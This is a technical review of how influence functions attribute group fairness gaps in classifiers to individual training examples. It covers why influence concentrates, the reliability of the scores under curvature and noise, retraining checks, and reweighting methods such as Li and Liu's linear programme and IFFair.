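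Suppose two examples both have the label 1. The model gives the first a probability of 0.05, so its residual is 0.95, and gives the second a probability of 0.98, so its residual is 0.02. If their alignments are equal, the first has 47.5 times as much influence as the second. If the first also has five times the alignment, it has about 240 times as much.

The formula reproduces the scores in the earlier two-group example. Every minority record there has an alignment of −10 and every majority record an alignment of 1.1. A minority negative has a residual of −0.20, so its influence is (−0.20) × (−10) / 10,000 = 0.0002, as before.

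Broderick, Giordano and Meager derived the same kind of product for linear regression, where an example's influence is proportional to its residual times its input. Those residuals have no upper limit, whereas residuals in logistic regression cannot exceed 1. If the logistic regression scores have a power-law tail, it must therefore come from the alignments.

An experiment by Bhatt and colleagues shows both factors. They used a model that predicted whether law students would pass their first year, and scored the students' records by their influence on the equalised odds gap. The eight records that increased the gap most all belonged to students who passed despite low admission test scores, between 14 and 26 out of 48. A search for a more varied set also found women who failed despite scores as high as 45. Among the 5% of records that increased the gap most, the model had classified only 26%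 correctly, compared with 60% of all records. Women made up 80% of this 5% but only 45% of the data.

### Why multiplication produces a long tail

A product is close to zero if either factor is, but it is very large only if both are large. Multiplying two independent, normally distributed quantities therefore gives scores with a sharper peak and longer tails than a normal distribution. About 22% of the products lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, compared with 8% of normally distributed scores. The top 1% of examples account for about 12% of the positive influence, compared with 7% if scores were normally distributed.

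Residuals are not normally distributed, and they are even more uneven in a model that fits well. Suppose a model gives one label a 98% probability for every example and is right 98% of the time. The 98% of examples it gets right have residuals of size 0.02, and the other 2% have residuals of size 0.98. Since 0.98 × 0.02 equals 0.02 × 0.98, the misclassified 2% account for half of the total residual.

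The table shows the resulting concentration if the alignments are normally distributed and independent of the residuals.

| Model's confidence and accuracy | Share of positive influence held by the top 1% |
|---|---|
| All residuals equal in size | 7% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 98% | 50% |

Influence can be highly concentrated even if no example has unusual inputs. As the model fits better, a larger share of the influence comes from the few examples it still gets wrong.

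In real data, the two factors are probably not independent. Several common properties of training examples increase one factor or both, but researchers have tested only some of them on differences between groups:

| Property of the example | Factor it increases | What experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a small group | Mainly alignment | Error in each group |
| Has a wrong label | Residual | Error in each group |
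| Is atypical, so the model memorises it | Residual when left out of training | Accuracy on individual test images |
| Contains a rare pattern | Alignment | Response to the pattern |
| Is hard and contains a misleading clue | Residual | Accuracy on the worst group |

### Small groups and wrong labels

Records in the two-group example have more influence if their group is smaller, because the size of their alignment is 1 divided by the group's share of the data. Small groups can also have larger residuals, because training minimises the average loss and a small group contributes little to that average.

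A wrong label increases the residual. If a model correctly predicts 0.9 for a positive example, the residual is 0.1. Mislabeling the example as negative changes the residual to −0.9, which makes the example's influence nine times as large and reverses its sign.

The effect of label errors on the gap depends on where they occur. Flipping a random 5% of the labels in both groups of the earlier example would raise the minority's rate from 0.20 to 0.23 and the majority's from 0.30 to 0.32, narrowing the gap from 0.10 to 0.09. Recording 100 minority positives as negatives would affect only 1% of the data, but it would halve the minority's rate and double the gap to 0.20.

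In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) randomly flipped up to 30% of the training labels in census, credit and online comment data. They then measured each group's calibration error, which is the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. On every dataset, the calibration error changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest. Flipping 5% of the labels was enough to cause significant changes in the smallest groups.

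Random flipping corrupts about the same proportion of labels in every group, so a higher error rate can't explain why small groups are harmed more. The researchers suggest that a small group has too few correct labels left for the model to learn its pattern. Training methods designed to tolerate label errors didn't solve this. In an image dataset with a 30% minority, they protected the majority's calibration when fewer than 25% of the labels were wrong, but the minority's calibration suffered even at low error rates.

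These results concern fairness more directly than most of the evidence in this section, although Adebayo and colleagues measured each group's error separately, not the difference between groups. The labelling errors were also artificial. Real ones may be concentrated in one group, which could be much worse, or in ambiguous cases that have little effect. Jain and colleagues noticed real labelling errors among the most harmful CelebA images but did not count them.

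Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether influence scores can find wrong labels. They flipped 10–30% of the training labels and checked how many of the 50 highest-ranked examples had flipped labels. Ranking examples by their influence on calibration did 10–40% better than the alternatives. Ranking by training loss worked poorly, possibly because models can memorise wrong labels and then have a low loss on them.

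One of their scores estimates the effect of changing an example's label instead of removing the example. In logistic regression, this effect depends only on the alignment, because flipping a label always changes the residual by 1. Relabelling a minority negative in the two-group example should therefore narrow the gap by 10/10,000, or 0.001, five times the effect of deleting it. This is why relabelling 100 records closed the gap, while the linear estimate for deletion was 500 records.

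In another test, the researchers trained logistic regression models on data with 20% label errors. They flipped the labels of the 20% of examples with the highest label influence and briefly trained the models again. Calibration improved in every group, and it improved most in the smallest group.

### Examples that models memorise

A flexible model can fit an unusual example almost perfectly, leaving a small residual even if the example has changed the model a lot. The residual that matters is the one the example would have if the model had trained without it. In linear regression, this equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 − h, where the leverage h is how much the prediction for an example moves when its own label changes by 1. An example with a residual of 0.05 and a leverage of 0.95 would have a residual of 1 if left out of training.

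Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, similarly defined memorisation as the probability that a model classifies an example correctly when the example is in its training data, minus the probability that it does so when only that example is removed. A score near 1 means the model gets the example right only because it trained on it.

Feldman's theory explains why accurate models memorise. Suppose each class consists of many subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles, and most are rare. Some will appear only once in the training data. Such an example may represent a subpopulation that will appear again, or it may be an outlier that never will. The learning algorithm can't distinguish the two, so it has to memorise both to get close to the best possible accuracy.

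Feldman calculated how much error increases when an algorithm doesn't memorise, using 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations. The subpopulations' frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. An algorithm that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimal rate, which is about 15% in his example with ten classes.

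To test the theory on real images, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. They gave each training image a memorisation score by comparing the networks that had seen it with those that had not. On ImageNet, about 32% of the images scored at least 0.3. Removing these images reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images.

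ImageNet had 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs included 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had an effect that large. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but most of the others showed different scenes that looked alike.

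In CIFAR-100, a smaller image collection, removing the training images in such pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. So a single example can strongly influence a few test cases and have almost no effect on the rest.

A gap between groups averages over all test cases, so this influence matters for the gap only if the affected cases belong mostly to one group. Feldman and Zhang infer that limiting memorisation harms under-represented subpopulations most, though they did not measure accuracy by demographic group. Other researchers had already observed a similar effect with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can depend on any one example.

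If their inference is correct, many memorised examples from a small group are helpful because they raise the group's accuracy. Removing them would widen the gap, so their influence is negative. The theory therefore explains why some examples have extreme scores, but not why those examples should be harmful.

An example's memorisation score is also weak evidence of its effect on other cases. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, points out that models probably memorise all rare examples, but only some of these affect any test case. Useless or mislabelled examples can have the same memorisation scores as useful ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that it is unclear how far the proofs that memorisation is necessary apply to more typical datasets.

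Memorisation also limits how far the formula for logistic regression applies to neural networks. Researchers often treat a network's last layer as a logistic regression on the features computed by the earlier layers. When Feldman and Zhang kept those features fixed and retrained only the last layer, just 38 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Most of the memorisation happens in the earlier layers, so methods that score or retrain only the last layer, as Qiao and colleagues did with their neural network, may miss some of the most influential examples.

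### Rare patterns

A few examples can also have a large influence because they are the only ones that contain a pattern. In logistic regression, the curvature H for a pattern's weight is roughly proportional to the number of examples that contain the pattern. If only three images contain it, each has about 1,000 times as much effect on that weight as it would if 3,000 did, assuming the same residuals. Rare words were influential in the word embeddings for the same reason.

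In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested how many examples a network needs to learn such a pattern. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or random noise, to a few training images of one class. They then added the same pattern to test images and counted how often it raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 10 percentage points.

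With the strongest noise pattern, this happened significantly more often after only one to three such images in a training set of 50,000 or 60,000. Fainter patterns needed more examples. Across seven patterns, the correlation between a pattern's strength and how well the networks learned it was between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the dataset.

The effect also occurred with natural images. The researchers removed every training image with a particular setting, such as autumn, and then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, adding ten images was enough to make the network significantly more likely to misclassify other objects in that setting as that kind of object.

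Yang and colleagues did not measure a gap between groups, so their results don't show that a handful of examples can create a large one. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, because these images did not contain the pattern. The effect on a gap is limited in the same way. If 2% of one group's test cases contain a pattern, changing the decisions on those cases can change the group's approval rate by at most 2 percentage points. A pattern that is rare in training can have a large effect only if it is much more common in the cases the model later decides.

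Retraining without the examples should remove what the network learned from them. Yang and colleagues also tried two methods that approximate this retraining with less computation: incremental retraining, which continues training from the existing model, and an influence function for groups of examples. Neither was effective. So influence functions can fail to undo the effect of a few examples even when researchers know exactly which ones to remove.

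Weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and random noise added to the input images worked better. Both reduced the networks' reliance on the pattern without much loss of accuracy, although neither eliminated it. This fits the formula, because a penalty adds curvature in every direction, which matters most in directions that the data barely constrain.

### Hard examples with a misleading clue

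The most direct test of the residual is in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025), which studies spurious features. These are clues that accompany a label in the training data but have nothing to do with what the label means. Mulchandani and Kim ranked the images in one CIFAR-10 class by the size of the model's error early in training. They then drew the same line through the middle of 100 images, or 0.2% of the training set, and varied which images they chose.

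When the line was on the 100 hardest images, the network misclassified almost every test image of another class that had the same line, but it misclassified almost none when the line was on the 100 easiest. The line was the same in both cases, so alignment should have been similar, and the main difference was how much the network could still gain from using it. With the easy images, the network relied on the line early in training but stopped once it had learned to recognise the objects themselves.

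Mulchandani and Kim repeated the test with groups of 100 images, ordered from easiest to hardest, and found that reliance on the line grew faster than linearly. But they plotted it against the rank of each group, not the size of its error. If errors rise steeply among the hardest images, influence proportional to the residual would produce the same curve.

They also trained a gender classifier on a version of CelebA in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. The classifier learned to associate glasses with men and misclassified many women who wore them. Removing the hardest tenth of the images of men with glasses substantially raised accuracy on women with glasses. Removing the easiest 97% did not help, so the remaining 3% were enough to sustain the bias. This is some of the clearest evidence that a few examples can cause a measured group disparity.

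The hardest examples can also reduce bias. In Waterbirds, the background is a strong clue to the type of bird, so the images that a network finds hard are mainly the exceptions, such as landbirds against water. These images have large residuals, but training on them discourages the network from relying on the background, so removing them would make the bias worse.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for when this happens. Let α be the share of examples that fit the misleading pattern, and let βₛ and β_c be the strengths of the misleading clue and the genuine one. In a simplified model of neural network training, the misleading clue dominates the early stages if

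βₛ (2α − 1) > β_c

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of examples that fit the pattern minus the share that contradict it. If 95% fit, the misleading clue only has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the genuine one, but if 60% fit, it has to be five times as strong. When the condition holds, the expected loss early in training is below log 2 (the loss of a 50–50 guess) for every example that fits the pattern and above it for every exception. The loss then shows whether the background matches the bird rather than whether the bird is hard to recognise.

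Fazla and Hashemi therefore measure the two kinds of difficulty separately. They first train a model to rely on the misleading clue by giving more weight to the examples it already predicts well. They then freeze it and train a second model alongside it to learn what the first one missed. Each model's loss on an image, added up over training, gives one of that image's two difficulty scores. On Waterbirds, training a network on 10% of the images, chosen using these scores and without group labels, improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over standard training.

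## How far can the influence scores be trusted?

Influence scores usually find sets of examples whose removal changes a simple model's behaviour, but they predict the size of the change less reliably. In deep networks, a single example's influence is often too small to distinguish from the randomness of training, so its score can't be checked. Errors in the scores also distort how concentrated the influence appears to be. Ignoring curvature and interactions between examples can hide examples that matter, while noise exaggerates the importance of the top-ranked ones.

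### What a straight line misses

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example by extrapolating from the effect of slightly reducing its weight. To test how well this works for large groups of examples, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including hospital records, emails and images. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups had similar inputs, some had strong influence on the same test case, and some were random. They then retrained the model without each group in turn.

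The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small. Some of this correlation probably comes from the range of group sizes, since larger groups tend to have larger effects. The correlation was lower, at 0.77 to 0.86, when each group consisted of the examples written by one MultiNLI crowdworker.

One of the measures Koh and colleagues used was the model's weighted sum for a single test case. They did not measure bias, but in logistic regression the gap between two groups' average logits is the weighted sum for an imaginary case whose inputs are the differences between the groups' average inputs. Similar results are therefore likely for that kind of gap.

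Most of the error comes from the curvature. Removing examples changes the Hessian, but the influence function keeps using the Hessian of the full dataset. A more accurate approximation, the Newton step, uses H₋ₛ, the Hessian without the removed set S:

influence function: Δθ = (1/N) H⁻¹ Σ gₙ

Newton step: Δθ = (1/N) H₋ₛ⁻¹ Σ gₙ

Both sums run over the examples in S. The remaining examples constrain the parameters less, so the parameters usually move further than the influence function predicts. In most of the experiments, the Newton step came very close to retraining. But it needs a new inverse for every set, and its estimate for a set isn't the sum of its estimates for the individual examples, so we can't find the most influential set by sorting examples by their scores. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data in which the two approximations sometimes had opposite signs, so the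 high correlations on real data are not guaranteed.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, proposed a compromise, which is to take the Newton step for each example separately and add up the results. In logistic regression, this means dividing each influence score by 1 − hₙ, where hₙ is the example's leverage:

hₙ = pₙ(1 − pₙ) xₙᵀ H⁻¹ xₙ / N

If the loss includes no penalty on the parameters, the leverages of all examples add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. One of their datasets has 40,000 film reviews with 512 inputs each, so the average leverage is at most about 0.013 and the typical correction is about 1%. Another has 1,600 sound recordings, also with 512 inputs each, so the average leverage could be as high as 0.32, which would make the correction 47%.

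When Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, the rescaled scores were much closer to the results of retraining than the ordinary ones, although they were still noticeably off on the sound recordings. In another test, the researchers added a mislabelled test image to the training set, such as a car labelled "truck". The ordinary score underestimated how much removing this image would change the model's prediction for it, and the rescaled score was nearly right. Rescaling added almost no computing time, but it still requires the inverse Hessian, and the researchers tested it only on logistic regression.

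If all examples have similar leverage, the correction multiplies every score by about the same factor, so the top 1% hold the same share of influence. But removing fewer examples closes the gap than the ordinary scores suggest. If a few examples have much higher leverage than the rest, the ordinary scores can make some of the most influential examples look less influential than they are. On images of cats and dogs, the ordinary scores even ranked groups of examples in the wrong order.

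*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) shows how quickly these errors grow for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs. In the table, k is the number of removed examples and d is the number of parameters. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Removed set | Error of the Newton step | Difference between the Newton step and the influence function |
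|---|---|---|
| Random | kd/N² | (k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5)/N² |
| Worst case | (k² + kd)/N² | (k² + k^0.5 d^1.5)/N² |

If the number of parameters, d, is much larger than the number of removed examples, k, the influence function's error is about √(d/k) times the Newton step's, or about ten times with 1,000 parameters and 10 removed examples. If k is larger than d, both worst-case errors grow with k², so the Newton step has no clear advantage. The change in the parameters grows roughly in proportion to k, so doubling k roughly doubles the error relative to that change.

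The proof assumes that k and d are both much smaller than √N. Sattigeri and colleagues trained on 21,815 examples from Adult, so √N is about 148. Removing 500 of them is outside the range the proof covers, although Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect the behaviour to change abruptly there.

### Examples that hide one another

Even perfect scores for single examples can mislead, because the effect of removing a set is not the sum of the effects of removing its members. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call it amplification when the joint effect is larger than the sum. Their simplest case is a linear regression with c identical copies of an example, each with leverage h:

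effect of removing all c copies / effect of removing one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

For ten copies with a leverage of 0.01, the ratio is 11, so adding up single effects is nearly right. With a leverage of 0.09, the ratio is 91. While nine copies remain, they hold the model in place, and removing one changes little. (The same formula explains why closing the gap in the two-group example took 334 deletions instead of 500, since the minority negatives there are identical and each has a leverage of 0.001.)

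The opposite problem is cancellation, when removing a second example undoes part of the effect of removing the first. This can happen even when both examples have positive scores, so removing the top two examples on the list may work less well than removing only the first.

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* gives worked examples of such failures in linear regression. Each dataset below contains a small set of points, about 1% or less of the total, whose removal reverses the sign of a slope. The last two columns show whether the method found such a set.

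| Data | Points to remove | Slope before and after | Influence scores | Exact leave-one-out effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, one distant outlier | 1 of 1,001 | about 1 → about −1 | No | Yes |
| Artificial, small distant cluster | 10 of 1,010 | 0.52 → −0.99 | No | No |
| Activity of two genes in mouse cells | 172 of 65,539 | 0.536 → −0.003 | No | No |
| House price and pool area | 3 of 340 | 207.78 → −6.66 | No | No |

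The outlier in the first row lies so far from the other points that it pulls the line almost exactly through itself, so its residual and influence score are both close to zero. Exact leave-one-out effects solve this problem, but they fail on a cluster of ten points, because removing one leaves nine that still pull the line toward them. For the mouse cells, both methods failed even when they could remove 656 points, almost four times as many as necessary.

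A greedy search found a suitable set in every case. It removes the point with the largest effect, refits the model, recalculates all the effects and repeats. For 75,000 points with 50 inputs, the greedy methods took just over a minute, while adding up single scores took a few hundredths of a second. That is practical for linear regression, but removing 500 examples from a neural network's training data this way would require training the network 500 times. Hu and colleagues found that recalculating the scores between removals also helped with classification and with small neural networks.

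All the points that caused these failures had extreme leverage, which would have been visible in a simple plot of the data. A classifier's residuals can't exceed 1, so classifiers may fail differently. The greatest danger for a study of bias is probably a cluster of near-copies in a small group, such as one comment about a minority that many users reposted. Each copy would have a low score, so the list of scores would show no concentration even if the cluster as a whole determined the result.

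### Deep networks and the randomness of training

The derivation of the influence function assumes that training has one best solution, but deep networks have many. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how much this matters. They took the 40 training images with the most influence on a test image, retrained the network without each one in turn, and calculated the rank correlation between the influence scores and the actual changes in loss. The table shows their results for the test image with the highest loss, for networks trained with weight decay. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

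| Network, from shallow to deep | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Each correlation comes from 40 training images and one test image, so individual figures are imprecise, but the downward trend is clear. Widening the layers from 8 units to 50 also lowered the correlation, from 0.82 to 0.56, in a tiny network that classified iris flowers. In another tiny iris network, leaving out weight decay lowered it from 0.97 to 0.51, though some networks trained on CIFAR-10 had higher correlations without it.

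On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining was unreliable. The researchers continued training the finished network without the chosen image instead of starting again. When they did this with all the images included, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large with nothing removed can easily hide the effect of one image out of 1.2 million.

Later work has therefore examined the test as well as the scores. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) revisited the earlier experiments, starting with models that satisfy the convexity assumption, and analysed the procedures researchers use to validate influence functions.

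Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the noise. They trained small image classifiers ten times with each training image and ten times without it, and kept five checkpoints from each run. For each pair of training and test images, they tested whether removing the training image changed the loss on the test image by more than the noise. With random starting parameters, the average p-value was 0.33 for a training set of 150 digits and 0.69 for one of 500 CIFAR-10 images. Most single images therefore had no detectable effect, even in such small training sets. A well-calibrated test averages 0.5 when there is no effect, and 0.69 is higher, so the exact p-values should be treated with some caution.

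The starting parameters caused more noise than the order of the training images. When every run on the digits began from the same parameters, the average p-value fell to 0.025. Fixing the starting parameters makes scores easier to verify, but the results then apply only to networks trained from those parameters.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". In their view, training draws a model at random from a distribution, and removing an example shifts that distribution slightly. An attribution method should predict this shift rather than the result of any one run. Even an accurate method should therefore be expected to correlate poorly with a few retrainings.

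Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a new justification for influence functions, based on unrolled differentiation, which follows every step of training to calculate how the final parameters depend on an example's weight. They proved that its result converges to the influence function, apart from movement in directions where the loss is flat. The proof doesn't need a single best solution, but it assumes that the training steps shrink over time and that training settles quickly into a local minimum. On a small task, predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 0.9 late in training. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends the distributional approach to large language models.

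This argument explains how scores could be right on average even when single retrainings contradict them, but it doesn't show that they are right for large networks. In a test on the digits, Nguyen and colleagues averaged over their runs and still found no correlation between influence functions and retraining, although those averages were noisy too.

The distributional view also shows that an example can change how much a model's output varies between runs, as well as its average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found training images whose removal had little effect on the average output but a large effect on the variation. An example could similarly make a model's group disparity less predictable without raising it on average, and ordinary influence scores would not show this.

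Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, question whether the influence of single examples is meaningful in very large datasets, where removing one is unlikely to have a statistically significant effect. They score groups of similar examples instead, which made several attribution methods up to 10 to 50 times faster. The effect of a group is easier to verify, but a group score doesn't show whether the influence is spread across the group or comes from one member.

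### Why the top of the list is exaggerated

Noise distorts influence scores most when we select the highest ones. Suppose each measured score is the true influence plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top 1% of measured scores average 3.8, but the true influences of the same examples average only 1.9. These examples reached the top partly because their errors were large and positive, so removing them would produce only half the predicted change.

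The table extends this calculation. The true influences are normally distributed in every row, so the top 1% of examples by true influence hold 7% of the positive influence. The third column is the summed true influence of the examples with the highest measured scores, divided by the total true positive influence.

| Error in the scores | Share that the top 1% appear to hold | Share they really hold | Part of the predicted change that is real |
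|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 7% | 100% |
| As large as the true influences | 7% | 5% | 50% |
| Three times as large | 7% | 2% | 10% |
| 30 times as large for 1% of examples, none for the rest | 26% | 4% | 11% |

In the last row, the true influences have no long tail, but noise creates one in the scores. The top 1% appear to hold about as much influence as they would under a power law with exponent 1.5. Unequal errors like these are plausible because an error in the inverse Hessian is multiplied by the example's gradient. The examples that the model predicts worst can therefore have both the largest scores and the largest errors.

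Equal errors leave the apparent share unchanged here only because the true influences are normally distributed. If the true influences are long-tailed, equal errors hide part of the tail, as Grosse and colleagues suspected in their language models. So the measured concentration can be too high or too low, depending on how the errors are distributed.

Scoring the examples twice, with different random seeds and different halves of the validation data, would show how serious the problem is. If the errors in the two lists are independent and equally large, the correlation between the lists is the share of the variation in scores that is real. With normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.5 means that about half the predicted change will disappear on retraining. Comparing the lists doesn't catch errors shared by both, such as those from ignoring curvature.

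Keeping only the scores that look reliable creates a selection problem. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for pairs of training and test images whose effect stands out from the noise. Their digit images gave 135,000 pairs, and if none of the images had any effect, a calibrated test at the 5% level would still flag about 6,750 pairs. Researchers would need a second set of training runs to tell which effects are real.

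### What a sound retraining check requires

Retraining without the chosen examples is the best way to test a prediction, but a single run is weak evidence. Suppose a model's gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.02 at the 5% level, we need about 6 runs with the chosen examples and 6 without. For a change of 0.005, we need about 64 of each, and for a change of 0.0002, about 39,000. Retraining is therefore a realistic way to check sets of examples, but usually not single ones. Each run should start from new random parameters, unless the question is about one particular starting point.

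The check also needs several random removals of the same size, to show how much the gap changes merely because the model has less data. A stricter comparison removes random examples with the same mix of groups and labels as the chosen set. If that shrinks the gap as much, the improvement comes from the balance between the groups rather than the particular examples removed.

The final measurement needs test cases that were not used to score the examples or choose settings, such as the number of removals or Fair-IJ's scaling factor. Otherwise, the choice of removals may fit chance patterns in the validation data, and the gap will look smaller than it would for new people. The test set must also be large enough. With 200 people in each group and approval rates of 30% and 20%, the gap has a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points, and more training runs cannot reduce it. Measuring every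 model on the same people gives a more precise estimate of the change in the gap than of the gap itself, and resampling those people shows how precise that estimate is.

Comparing the predicted and actual change after removing sets of several sizes is a better test than checking a single set. One accurate prediction could be luck, because ignoring curvature usually makes predictions too small, selection makes them too large, and the two errors can cancel. They are easier to separate across a range of sizes, because the error from curvature grows with the size of the set, while selection already exaggerates the effect of small sets. A successful check shows only that removing the chosen set is enough to produce the change. A smaller set with the same effect may exist, which the scores miss because its members interact.

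## Does deleting or reweighting influential examples reduce bias?

Deleting or reweighting influential examples usually narrows the gap between groups in simple classifiers, often with little loss of accuracy. But giving the same weight to all examples that share a group and label can work just as well, so the benefit doesn't always come from finding individual examples. In language models, deleting or reweighting the examples with the highest influence scores has had weak and inconsistent effects, while rewriting them has had much stronger effects.

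### What each intervention changes

Yao and Liu extended influence scores beyond deletion. They ask how a model's unfairness would change if a training example came from a different group, had a different label or had different features. They call these predefined changes concepts, so the estimated effect is the example's concept influence. Changing an example amounts to removing the old version and adding the new one. If the old version has influence I and the new one has influence I′, then

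predicted change in the gap = I′ − I

In the two-group example, this gives the earlier figure of −0.0010 for relabelling a minority negative as positive. The table compares this relabelling with other changes to the same 10,000 records.

| Change to the data | Predicted change in the gap per record | Records needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a minority negative | −0.0002 | 334 |
| Add a minority positive | −0.0008 | 143 |
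| Move a majority positive to the minority | −0.0009 | 127 |
| Relabel a minority negative as positive | −0.0010 | 100 |

The third row shows how much the gap depends on which group the positive records came from, though changing a person's recorded group isn't a realistic way to make a model fairer.

*Towards Algorithmic Fairness by Means of Instance-Level Data Re-weighting* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, 2024) suggests that scores like these could also guide data collection. In the table, adding 143 minority positives closes the gap. But if only 20% of the minority population is positive, a random sample of new minority records leaves the gap at 0.10, regardless of its size. Collecting only the helpful records would make the training data less representative. This is easier to justify when the existing data already under-represents the people those records describe, or when the aim is to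 reduce errors on a small group.

The best intervention also depends on who is using it. Richardson et al. (2023), who coined the term "influential fairness" for using influence functions to make bias mitigation more transparent, describe four types of practitioner and offer a range of solutions because applications have different needs. The law can also limit the choice. In *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, Li and Liu (2022) only lower the weights of existing examples, partly because training on altered or invented data might be legally questionable.

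### Lowering weights with a linear programme

Li and Liu give each training example two influence scores, one for its effect on the gap between groups and one for its effect on validation loss. Deleting a combination of examples can then narrow the gap without reducing accuracy. For instance, deleting example A might lower the gap by 0.003 but raise the loss by 0.002, while deleting example B might raise the gap by 0.001 but lower the loss by 0.002. Deleting both would lower the gap by 0.002 and leave the loss unchanged.

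Li and Liu proved that such a combination exists under mild conditions, mainly that the gap can still be improved and that the gradients of the gap and the loss do not lie along the same line. The theorem covers the changes that influence functions predict, not the results of retraining. It guarantees only some improvement, which may be much smaller than the gap.

To find the weights, they solve a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Let δₙ be the amount by which example n's weight falls, so that 1 means deletion. With M for the gap and Iₙ for the example's influence on it, the programme is

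minimise Σₙ δₙ, subject to

Σₙ δₙIₙ = M

predicted change in validation loss ≤ 0

0 ≤ δₙ ≤ 1

The first constraint closes the predicted gap, and the objective minimizes the change to the data. If no solution exists, Li and Liu narrow the gap as far as they can within a fixed limit on weight changes. They use validation data to adjust the constraints for errors in the predictions, then retrain the model with the new weights.

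This reweighting method works almost entirely by deleting examples. If a linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one in which the number of variables strictly between their limits is no larger than the number of constraints other than those limits. Here there are two such constraints, so at most two examples need a fractional weight, and the rest either keep their full weight or are deleted. Without the constraint on the loss, the programme would delete the highest-scoring examples until the predicted gap closed.

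### Group influence in IFFair

IFFair, the method of Yang and colleagues, measures how each example affects the loss of each group. For example n and group a, the group influence is

Jₐ(n) = Σₘ gₘᵀ H⁻¹ gₙ

where the sum runs over the members m of group a. Apart from a factor of 1/N, it estimates how much the group's total loss would rise if the model trained without example n. The method looks for examples whose removal would help the unprivileged group relative to the privileged one. It has two variants:

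- IFFair-Uniform selects examples whose removal would lower the unprivileged group's loss and raise the privileged group's loss. It gives all of them the same new weight, between 0 and 1. The weight minimises the sum of several fairness gaps, each divided by its original size, while keeping the loss of performance within a set limit.
- IFFair-Diverse selects every example for which the unprivileged group's influence minus the privileged group's influence is negative. A linear programme then gives each example its own weight.

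The programme for IFFair-Diverse also minimises the total weight removed. One constraint requires the improvement in fairness to be at least a fraction λ_f of what deleting every selected example would achieve. Another does the same for overall performance with a fraction λ_u. With λ_f = 1, the programme has to delete every selected example, which can be far too many. In the two-group example, the total positive influence is 0.37 and the gap is only 0.10, so the linear estimate suggests that a λ_f of about 0.27 would be enough. Since this programme also has two constraints, nearly all the "diverse" weights can again be 0 or 1.

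Yang and colleagues define the group losses on the training data, which weakens the constraint on performance. When training reaches a minimum, the gradients of all training examples cancel out, so the two groups' gradients are equal and opposite. If removing an example lowers one group's loss, it therefore raises the other's by the same amount, to a first approximation, and the two variants select the same examples. If overall performance also means the training loss, each example's influence on it is close to zero, and the constraint has little effect. Li and Liu avoid this problem by using validation data.

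Yang and colleagues tested logistic regression on seven datasets, covering credit, bank marketing, income, law school, medical care, reoffending and violent crime. On each, they measured gaps in positive decisions (demographic parity), false positives, equalised odds and error rates, giving 28 pairs of dataset and metric. IFFair-Uniform cut the gap by more than half in 17 pairs, including nine where the reduction was close to 90%. IFFair-Diverse cut it by more than half in 19 pairs, including eight where the reduction was close to 90%. On average, IFFair-Diverse reduced the demographic parity gap by 54% and the false positive gap by 82%. The researchers report that none of the 28 gaps grew.

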